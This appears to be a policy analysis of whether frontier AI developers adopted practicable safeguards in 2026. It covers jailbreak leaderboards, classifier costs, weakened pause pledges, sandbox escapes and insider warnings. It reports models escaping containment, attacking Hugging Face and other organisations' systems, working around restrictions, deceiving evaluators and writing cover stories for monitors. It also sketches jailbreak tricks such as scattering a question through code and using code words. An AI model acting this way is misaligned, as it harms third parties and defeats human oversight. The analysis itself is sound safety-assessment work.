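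FAR.AI also has ties to the companies it ranks. Anthropic's researchers thank it for attacking earlier versions of their classifiers. According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI's own account of its work, its attacks on GPT-5 and its persuasion test led OpenAI and Google to make fixes. A company that has already seen FAR.AI's methods might do better on its test than on someone else's. This could inflate the top-ranked companies' results a little, but it is unlikely to explain a difference between zero jailbreaks and several hundred.

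Newer models have since replaced all four. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026, that chance was 1.4% for chemical misuse and 2.9% for biological misuse with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, twenty tries at chemical misuse would succeed at least once about 25% of the time against Astra and 69% of the time against Neon. Google was still behind OpenAI, but Gray Swan's methods differ too much from FAR.AI's to show whether the gap had narrowed since July.

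### What one safeguard costs

The best-documented safeguard is Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what the model may help with. For instance, it allows help with college chemistry homework but forbids help with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. Anthropic generates artificial examples from these rules and trains classifiers on them.

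Anthropic described the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025. They cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic reported that the guarded model needed 23.7% more computing power than the unguarded one, and that its refusal rate for harmless requests was 0.38 percentage points higher. The refusal figure came from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, too few to be statistically significant.

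Anthropic called this "only minimal additional cost" at the time. A year later, when its researchers had a cheaper system, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) said the same costs had "limited the deployment viability" of the first one. An assessor should look for the number behind any company's statement that a safeguard is cheap or unaffordable.

Attackers had found two ways around the first version. They could scatter a forbidden question through computer code and have the model reassemble it, or tell the model to answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals. Anthropic responded with a classifier that reads each answer together with the question. This more than halved the rate of serious breaks but needed 50% more computing than the old classifiers.

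The researchers then reduced the computation it needed in stages. First they added a smaller classifier that screened all traffic and passed only about a tenth of it to the larger one. Next they replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces while writing its answer. The probe adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the final decision combines both scores.

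| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious breaks per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to computation. Its table supports this, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is about 0.8%. But the 1% applies to traffic on Claude Opus 4, a large model. The same classifier would add a larger percentage to the computation needed to run a smaller one.

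The new refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, is only about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the older type of system on real traffic. Anthropic reports a drop of 87% because it compares the new rate with the original 0.38%. Two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The last year's work therefore mainly reduced the computing required, without making refusals much more frequent.

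The evidence that the cheaper version is also stronger is encouraging but thin. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts and found one serious break, but no jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. At the old system's rate, they would have found between three and four serious breaks on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. That estimate treats the attempts as independent, which they weren't quite. Expert testers outside the bounty programme had already found universal jailbreaks in the version with two ordinary classifiers, though this took much effort and automated tools. All these tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they don't show what equally good protection against cyber misuse would cost.

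### Staff, delay and lost use

Developers must pay for staff as well as computing. The paper on the new classifiers has 29 authors, including specialists in infrastructure, monitoring and red-teaming. Some must have spent only a small part of their time on it, and other people who helped are not listed. If all 29 had worked on nothing else for a year, at an assumed and generous $1 million each, their work would have cost $29 million. A company that copies the published method should spend less.

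Time may be harder to find than money. Gleave thinks safeguards take about a year of repeated testing and repair before they are ready for a commercial product. Most of that work can happen while a company builds and sells its models, because classifiers are separate from the model and a developer can add them to a model already in use. A probe, however, depends on one model's internal workings, so each new model needs its own. A company that starts only when its next model is finished may therefore have to delay the launch. A company that started when Anthropic published its first results would have had about 18 months before FAR.AI's test.

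Wrongly refusing harmless requests affects some users more than others. One wrong refusal in 2,000 is a small nuisance to most people, but Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than a comparable external classifier did. When Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated this as a biology question and switched him to a weaker model. Developers can accept such wide margins in biology because they lose few customers there. Gleave doubts that they could do the same for cyber misuse, because programmers bring in much of the revenue. Artificial Analysis now scores how models handle both harmful and harmless requests in a single index, which should make it easier to compare how much legitimate use each company's safeguards block.

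### Working the gross disproportion test

When a measure makes a harm less likely, its benefit in the British test is the value of the harm multiplied by the reduction in probability. With *d* as the disproportion factor, a developer must adopt the measure whenever

reduction in yearly probability ≥ yearly cost ÷ (*d* × value of the harm)

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion a year on running its models, and misuse could cause a disaster valued at $100 billion. A classifier that adds 1% to the running costs would cost $50 million a year. It would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of the disaster by 1 in 2,000, for example by halving a chance of 1 in 1,000. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to adopt it for a reduction of 1 in 20,000.

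| Costs counted | Yearly cost | Pays for itself from | Required from, if *d* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% extra computing | $50 million | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| The same, plus staff and lost use | $89 million | about 1 in 1,120 | about 1 in 11,200 |
| 23.7% extra computing | $1.185 billion | about 1 in 84 | about 1 in 840 |

The middle row adds the $29 million for staff and $10 million for lost use. The $10 million is what customers would lose if they got $20 billion of value a year from the models and wrong refusals took away 0.05% of it. Neither amount changes the result much, but a delayed launch could matter far more. If the safeguard also delayed a model by a month and that cost the developer $400 million in profit, the total would be $489 million, and the thresholds would be about 1 in 200 and 1 in 2,000.

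On these assumptions, it was debatable whether the first classifiers were worth their cost. In early 2025, a company could have argued in good faith that they would lower the yearly chance of disaster by less than 1 in 840, particularly if its models were not yet very helpful to a weapon-maker. At a computing cost of 1%, a company making the same argument has to believe that the classifiers would lower that chance by less than 1 in 20,000. The fall in computing costs made the case for adopting them almost 24 times stronger without any change in the estimate of the danger. So the year of a release matters a great deal when judging a developer for not having such a safeguard.

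If the harm were $10 billion, every threshold would be ten times harder to meet. The factor of 10 is only an illustration. A company new to the technique may not reach 1% immediately, but it wouldn't have to start at 23.7% because the cheaper design is public. Nobody knows the true reduction in probability, and whether that makes the calculation useless is a question for later. The calculation at least shows how small a reduction a developer has to believe in before refusing becomes hard to justify.

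The calculation also assumes that blocking an attacker prevents the harm. Someone whom Claude refuses can try Grok, so a safeguard at one company removes less risk while a comparable model elsewhere is easy to break. Protecting the last weak model removes more risk, because attackers then have no comparable model that is easy to break. For this reason, the balance of costs and benefits in July 2026 favoured new safeguards at Google and xAI more than further ones at Anthropic and OpenAI.

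### Two laggards or a whole industry

FAR.AI's results support the conclusion that Google's and xAI's safeguards fall short of what is practicable. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were far weaker against common attacks than rival models, the better defences had been in commercial use for a year, and the one published price is low. Google and xAI might have cost figures that would change this conclusion, but neither has published any. Google's reply was about severity, not cost.

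Developers' safeguards may differ more because of priorities than ability. Gleave recalls reporting serious universal jailbreaks to one developer, which replied that fixing them was "not on our roadmap", while another treated the same kind of result as an emergency. He didn't name either. If this is typical, the companies with weaker safeguards had mostly decided to put their effort elsewhere, and the practicability test is meant to examine such decisions.

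None of this counts against Anthropic or OpenAI, which passed. How well the public is protected is a separate question from whether each company is at fault, and people who cite the leaderboard as proof that the industry neglects safety confuse the two. Protection may well depend on the weakest model an attacker can reach. It can therefore be poor even when half the companies have done well, and better classifiers at Anthropic would not fix the weaknesses in Grok.

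FAR.AI left open-weight models out of its first leaderboard because it had not settled on a fair standard for them, and Gleave reports that his team has never needed more than a few hours to break one. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, describes similarly large differences in how models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. Gleave expects that if every American developer adopted the best current safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China. Until open models become as capable as closed ones, bringing the closed models with weaker safeguards up to standard would still help.

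To find that even the leading companies fall short, an assessor has to name something they could reasonably do but haven't done. One candidate is sharing the examples they use to train refusals, or the methods for generating them. This would put little burden on the leaders and save the other companies some of the year that Gleave thinks they need. The main drawback is that a leaked list of questions that models should never answer might help attackers.

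Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is a more ambitious safeguard. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, its open-weight model, but it has not become standard practice. Gleave says this is because nobody wants to alter the most expensive stage of training. Trials are affordable, however. FAR.AI can train a close copy of one of Nvidia's small Nemotron models for about $100,000, and Gleave estimates that a much larger one, with 120 billion parameters, would cost around $2 million. That is a twenty-fifth of the $50 million that the cheap classifiers would cost the imaginary developer each year. Given the UK institute's doubts about the method, a frontier developer could reasonably decline to filter the data for its next flagship model, but it would struggle to justify skipping a trial because of the cost.

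## What developers promised, and what they added after incidents

Developers' promises and actions are also evidence of what they thought was feasible. If a company promised to pause at a danger threshold, it presumably believed that it could, and a company that installed a safeguard within weeks of an accident can't easily argue that the safeguard was impossible. But promises are easy to make while the danger is distant, and many precautions look obvious only after something has gone wrong.

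### From Seoul to weaker pledges

In May 2024 the UK government announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) among them. Each company promised a framework explaining when it would consider a severe risk "intolerable". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, they also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below agreed thresholds.

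This promise covered development as well as release, and it made no exception for what competitors might do. It was weak because nobody had set the thresholds yet. The companies were to define them with governments and others by early 2025, but each company that published a framework set its own. In February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) repeated that the company "remains committed" to the Seoul promises. Other signatories did less. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai to publish a full framework, more than two years after both had promised one.

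Several companies made their own pledges to pause and later weakened them. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Its 2026 policy promises a delay only when no competitor is close behind, because Anthropic fears that less careful developers would otherwise determine the pace of development.

OpenAI's first framework, also from 2023, ruled out further development of any model whose risk was still critical after safeguards. By April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* instead required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risks" while the company develops such a model. Work can continue if OpenAI's leaders consider the safeguards good enough, and they can reject the advice of the company's Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous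 model without comparable safeguards, but only after concluding that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that it might pause development or deployment if a model neared a danger threshold before protections were ready. In 2025 it added that its adoption of the protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It makes the same argument about weight security. Meta promised in February 2025 to stop developing a model if it could not reduce a critical risk. The Future of Life Institute counts all four companies among those that have "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally.

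None of these companies has reported a technical obstacle to stopping a training run. They probably came to expect a pause to hurt them more as the thresholds came nearer and competition grew. An assessor can therefore use the old pledges as evidence that a pause is possible, but not that it would do a company little harm.

Even a pledge that a developer hasn't withdrawn can be hard to enforce. A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). But the remaining commitments do have some effect. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capability, and it began to require monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. It confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*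 on 1 September and released the model with extra safeguards two days later.

### Whose practicability?

Competition can make a pause much more expensive. Suppose, for illustration, that a two-month pause would cost a developer $100 million in idle staff and equipment, and that pausing alone would cost it another $1 billion in business lost to rivals. With the disproportion factor of 10 from the earlier example, the developer would have to pause alone only if that would prevent at least $110 million of expected harm. If all developers paused together, none would lose business to another, and each would have to pause if its own pause would prevent at least $10 million of expected harm.

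If the benefit falls between those two figures, each developer has an excuse for carrying on, but the industry as a whole is doing less than it reasonably could. Most of the $1 billion is not a loss to society, because rivals gain it.

British safety law largely avoids this problem by holding competitors to the same rule. HSE doesn't accept that a precaution is impracticable merely because a particular employer can't afford it. No regulator has that authority over every frontier developer, so the companies would have to coordinate or persuade governments to make them.

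In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. None of the three specified what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. The Future of Life Institute objects that every such proposal depends on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on verifiable terms.

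Later statements were more supportive but not much more precise. In August, Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for the industry to slow down together. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* that OpenAI's chief executive had called for global standards. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards at a series of capability thresholds. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of the proposal, notes that OpenAI did not specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass.

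A company can draft those terms without its rivals' consent, so competition can't explain why the terms are missing. Competition better explains why there is no agreement, particularly one that includes Chinese companies.

### The containment failures of 2026

Developers often test a model without its usual safeguards to find out how dangerous it could be, and rely on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep it away from real systems. This arrangement failed at several companies in the summer of 2026. During a cybersecurity test in July, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

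OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in 141,006 test runs the company found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained access to real organisations' systems. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. Meta disclosed a similar incident in early August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) from Rep. Lieu's office.

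These failures count against Anthropic and OpenAI, which had the strongest defences against FAR.AI's jailbreak attacks. Both companies had let their own models reach other people's systems. An assessor who only compared the companies with each other might have missed this weakness, because both leaders shared it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work to make repairs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback) on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes pausing the company's cyber tests and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments.

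The first repairs were not enough to prevent an incident on 20 September, when an OpenAI research model found a gap in the company's network filtering and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI had a safety case for this training, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. Monitoring did detect the breach within 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours more to stop the run. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch had failed. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

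In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the resulting system, which a news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes in detail. OpenAI now trains frontier models without an internet connection, behind three layers of isolation that it regularly orders its strongest models to attack. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, they page the security team and stop the job automatically. A central system called Control Room can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no off switch. A model must pass a safety review before staff use it for ordinary work, and another before its public release. If the evidence is too weak, OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold the model.

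OpenAI also argues, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is still an aspiration, and the assumption that failed in September shows why.

Anthropic also had to strengthen its safeguards a second time. In August it made internet isolation the default for cyber tests, except where a test required access. In October it reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

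| Safeguard | Before the incident | After the incident | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring of research | Covered the work it considered riskiest, but not every run with tools | Required for all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | About six weeks |
| Anthropic's monitoring of tests | Mostly automated reviews of a sample afterwards | A classifier blocks escape attempts as they happen and alerts a person | About five weeks |
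| OpenAI's limits on internet access in training | A stored copy of the web, behind filters | No internet connection | About five weeks |
| OpenAI's ability to stop a run | About two and a half hours in September | Output stops within 35 seconds of an order | About seven weeks |

The last row exaggerates the improvement, because the 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, while the two and a half hours include the time staff spent investigating the alert.

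### Could they have acted sooner?

The speed of these changes is good evidence that they were feasible. None of them required a scientific discovery, and both companies made them while still investigating what had happened. But a company that adds a safeguard after an accident may be using what it learned from the accident, or overreacting to the risk. American courts make a similar distinction under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. An injured person can't use the defendant's later repairs to prove negligence, but may use them to prove that the repairs were feasible if the defendant disputes it.

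To show that OpenAI or Anthropic should have acted sooner, an assessor therefore needs evidence from before July that the company had reason to expect the danger. There is some such evidence for OpenAI. The Stack reports that OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj warned in a public talk on 1 July that models might attack the system they run on in an "overzealous" attempt to help. It also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received warnings about a possible hacking incident after models escaped from earlier test environments.

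OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. The best argument that critics are relying on hindsight is that OpenAI could not have repaired a flaw it did not know about, but security engineers build several layers of defence because they expect such flaws. Jason Keirstead, a technology executive at the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the models did not need direct access to that service, and that proper monitoring would have raised an alarm as soon as they escaped. Before the incidents, OpenAI already monitored some of its internal work and had described blocking outgoing connections by default as its normal practice, so neither monitoring nor isolation was new to it.

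OpenAI may have had a chance to intervene while the incident was under way. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, points out that the models' activity crashed the internal service they were misusing. OpenAI rebuilt it, and the models then regained access to the internet and attacked Hugging Face. How much of a chance this was depends largely on whether staff had recognised the cause of the crash before they rebuilt the service.

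Anthropic's own account makes it harder for the company to argue that the problem was clear only in hindsight. The company accepts that checking every route to the internet before the tests, and monitoring the logs as they came in, would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and found all three incidents by the next day. It was helped by knowing what had just happened at OpenAI, but whether a supposedly sealed test has reached the internet is an obvious thing to check, and Anthropic could have done the same search in May.

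Some proposed remedies would have worked less well than they seem to in hindsight. Anthropic first suggested that clearer instructions about which systems were off limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet. In later experiments, it edited one of the transcripts to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, but Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. The edit was not an explicit prohibition, so better instructions might still have helped, but an assessor should not treat them as a substitute for isolation and monitoring.

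In early April 2026, Anthropic had already concluded that its exposure to attack was increasing faster than its defences. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. It also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. The company later wrote that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all."

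This effort partly excuses Anthropic, which had reason to think that attacks on its own systems were more urgent. The effort also weakens any claim that the company lacked the staff or knowledge to secure its tests. Extending at least the basic checks to evaluations would have required a small part of what it was already spending.

Either company is open to criticism for only a fairly short period. Earlier models were much less able to break into real systems, so expensive containment would have removed less risk. By April 2026, Anthropic knew that its models could find and exploit serious software flaws, so criticism of its containment is much stronger for April to July 2026 than for 2025. The warnings The Stack describes suggest a similar period for OpenAI, though it isn't clear when the company received the earlier ones.

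The September escape also shows that "installed within weeks" describes monitoring better than isolation. OpenAI had spent the summer strengthening its network controls, and a model still found a way through. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that the company's own models, when told to attack the new defences, had found further ways to escape and to reach the internet. OpenAI has made several attempts at reliable isolation, and nobody knows whether the latest will hold. It is fair to criticise the companies for relying on too few layers of protection in the spring, but not for failing to build the November system by then.

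Their other possible reason for waiting was cost. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and says that its new security measures brought "great cost and delays". By comparison, Anthropic's latest classifiers add about 1%. If the monitored work used a quarter of a company's computing power, monitoring at OpenAI's 20% rate would add 5% to the total. A developer could reasonably refuse to use that much extra computing power for a model that couldn't break into anything, but refusing is much harder to justify when the test is meant to find out whether the model can.

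Competition is not a strong excuse, because OpenAI and Anthropic both made these changes without waiting for an agreement. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two weeks after announcing its August pause, which suggests that a developer can pause briefly and stay competitive. But Anthropic had also stopped some of its own training that summer, so this was not a clean test of one developer pausing alone.

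Using later repairs as evidence can also affect future disclosures. Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI had published its own. If critics treat each admission as proof of negligence, companies will have a reason to investigate less and publish less. It would be fairer to judge a developer more harshly for an incident it could have found but did not look for.

### Holding a model back

OpenAI and Anthropic each withheld a model from the public in 2026. Their decisions suggest that developers had a better option available, at least for the risks that come from release.

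In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more difficulty keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so customers waited a few extra weeks for a better model and could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

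Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser, sometimes for less than $50 per run. It could also write working exploits without human guidance. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a related model with safeguards, for general use and gave partners Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards.

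Restricted access preserves some of the benefit that a complete ban would lose, because defenders can use the model to find and repair flaws. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which new models may help defenders more than attackers. OpenAI also restricts access in biology, where it reserves a life-sciences model called Rosalind for users it has vetted.

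We can roughly estimate the cost of withholding a model using the invented developer from the cost calculation, whose customers got $20 billion of value a year from its models. If a new model would add 10% to that, delaying it for two months would cost customers about $333 million. Against a possible disaster valued at $100 billion, the benefit of the delay would match that cost if it lowered the chance of the disaster by 1 in 300. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to accept the delay for a reduction of 1 in 3,000. The cheap classifiers became obligatory at 1 in 20,000, so a developer has to believe the danger is considerably larger before it must withhold a model. Counting the developer's own lost profit would raise that threshold further.

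Withholding a model from release also leaves some risks in place. The model mainly responsible for the July break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI had no plans to release. Restricted access can fail too. Contractors reached Mythos Preview without permission in April. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests, in which testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The Seoul promise was broader because it covered development. OpenAI's decision in August to hold its largest training run came closer to keeping that promise than shelving a finished model did.

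The two cases weaken any argument that competition makes it impossible to hold back a commercially valuable model. They also raise the question of whether OpenAI was right to release GPT-5.6 broadly in July despite the UK institute's cyber jailbreaks. OpenAI could have limited the model's riskiest cyber abilities to vetted users until its defences improved. Nobody has published an estimate of whether this would have hurt defenders more than attackers.

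## How much weight insider warnings can bear

Whether a developer should have acted sooner depends partly on what its staff knew. Employees can see which safeguards a team asked for, what they would have cost and who rejected them. Very little of this information becomes public, and most public warnings from insiders are about other matters.

### Public warnings since 2024

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier developers, eleven of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They argued that companies know a great deal about "the adequacy of their protective measures" and have only weak obligations to share it, but they didn't name a missing safeguard. They asked companies to stop banning criticism, set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body, tolerate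 open criticism, and not punish people who go public after other channels have failed.

All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign openly. A few weeks earlier, Vox had reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped those terms after the report.

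Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, had resigned that May. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", meaning computing power. Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader and OpenAI's chief scientist, left the same week without criticising the company in public, which shows that two people with much the same access can leave very different evidence.

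Later warnings were often less specific than Leike's. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development". In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher left, partly to write poetry, according to Axios' *AI+* (2026). Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that in the same week OpenAI closed its mission alignment team, which was supposed to ensure that highly capable AI benefits everyone. Outsiders can confirm that a team has closed, but they can't confirm what protection it provided.

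In July 2026, employees of several competing developers published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the signature list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatures, 867 of them with names. Anthropic's staff supplied 533 and OpenAI's 330. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, so signing carried much less risk than it had in 2024.

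The statement also committed its signatories to less. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down now. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The statement is good evidence that concern is widespread among staff and their managers, but it is not evidence that staff were exposing something their employers wanted to hide.

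Jacob Coxon, who signed it, went further in September. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned saying that "Neither company is acting responsibly." According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first".

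Two Anthropic employees backed parts of this under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Both still worked at Anthropic when they wrote, so their posts are harder to dismiss as a grudge. But they mainly confirmed the danger and the lack of a solution, and neither identified a precaution that Anthropic had rejected.

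Some sceptics suspect that such warnings are advertising for powerful products. Coxon denied that his was a "marketing stunt" (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). His denial is easy to believe because he had just given up his job, weeks before Anthropic's expected stock-market listing.

### Six questions to ask

An assessor can put the same questions to a resignation letter, a leak or an evaluator's report.

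| Question | Gives a warning more weight | Gives it less |
|---|---|---|
| Access: what could the person see? | They ran the test or attended the meeting | They heard about it from colleagues |
| Specificity: what exactly do they claim? | A model, a date, a number, a decision | A mood, or a general fear |
| Corroboration: who else confirms it? | Documents, or people who learned of it separately | People repeating one another |
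| Motive: what do they gain? | Speaking costs them something | Speaking helps a rival, a campaign or a share price |
| Selection: who isn't speaking? | A survey of all staff, or of a random sample | Only people who resigned or contacted a reporter |
| Pressure: what could happen to them? | They can speak freely | Contracts, shares or confidentiality limit what they say |

Specificity matters most in practice, because nobody can corroborate a general sense of unease. Corroboration can also make up for a bad motive. If a resentful former employee produces an email showing that a manager refused to pay for a security measure, the resentment hardly matters once someone has authenticated the email.

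Pressure on insiders makes their individual warnings vaguer, since they have to leave out confidential details, and it also makes silence less reassuring. An assessor shouldn't assume that the details missing from a vague warning are damning, or that employees who say nothing are satisfied.

### The Axios report on unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen anonymous sources described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and said that some models hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders consider the problem fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

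The sources' access is uncertain. Mills describes them as familiar with the internal debates, which may mean that they ran the tests or only that they heard colleagues arguing about them. Some people who described the debates work outside the two companies. The sources' claims are moderately specific, identifying kinds of failure but not the model, the test or how often the failures happened.

Other evidence supports the insiders on control, including the containment failures since July and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The companies' replies to Mills also fit the insiders' account more than they contradict it. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed the first stage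 of training for one recent model to allow for more security.

The number of sources is less impressive than it looks. Suppose, with invented figures, that the two companies employ 10,000 people and that 2% of them would distrust the strongest models even if the safeguards were adequate. A persistent reporter would then have 200 worried people to find. What counts is how much likelier the story is if the safeguards are poor than if they are adequate:

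odds after the story = odds before × (chance of the story if safeguards are poor ÷ chance if they are adequate)

If those chances were 90% and 60%, the story would multiply the odds by 1.5, moving an assessor who began at 50% to 60%. A random survey of staff with a high response rate could move the assessor much further. Either company could commission one and publish the results.

The sources are anonymous, so their motives are hard to judge. Several fear that executives will put profits before safety, and talking to a reporter is one way to influence an argument they may be losing inside the company, though they could still be right. An assessor shouldn't hold anonymity against current employees, who have an obvious reason to want it.

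Mills' report is therefore strong evidence of a serious dispute inside both companies, and fairly good evidence that controlling the newest models is a real problem. It is weak evidence of how many employees hold each view. The disagreement over whether the problem can be fixed also affects what the companies should do, because waiting would give researchers time to fix a solvable problem. If the problem can't be fixed, a short delay achieves little, and the only better precaution may be not to build such models.

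### METR at Anthropic

After the Hugging Face break-in, a source told Axios that there was "a lot of real concern internally right now from researchers" (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Nobody could check that remark, and it would probably have been true of any company in that position. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has produced evidence from inside a developer, and that evidence is much easier to assess.

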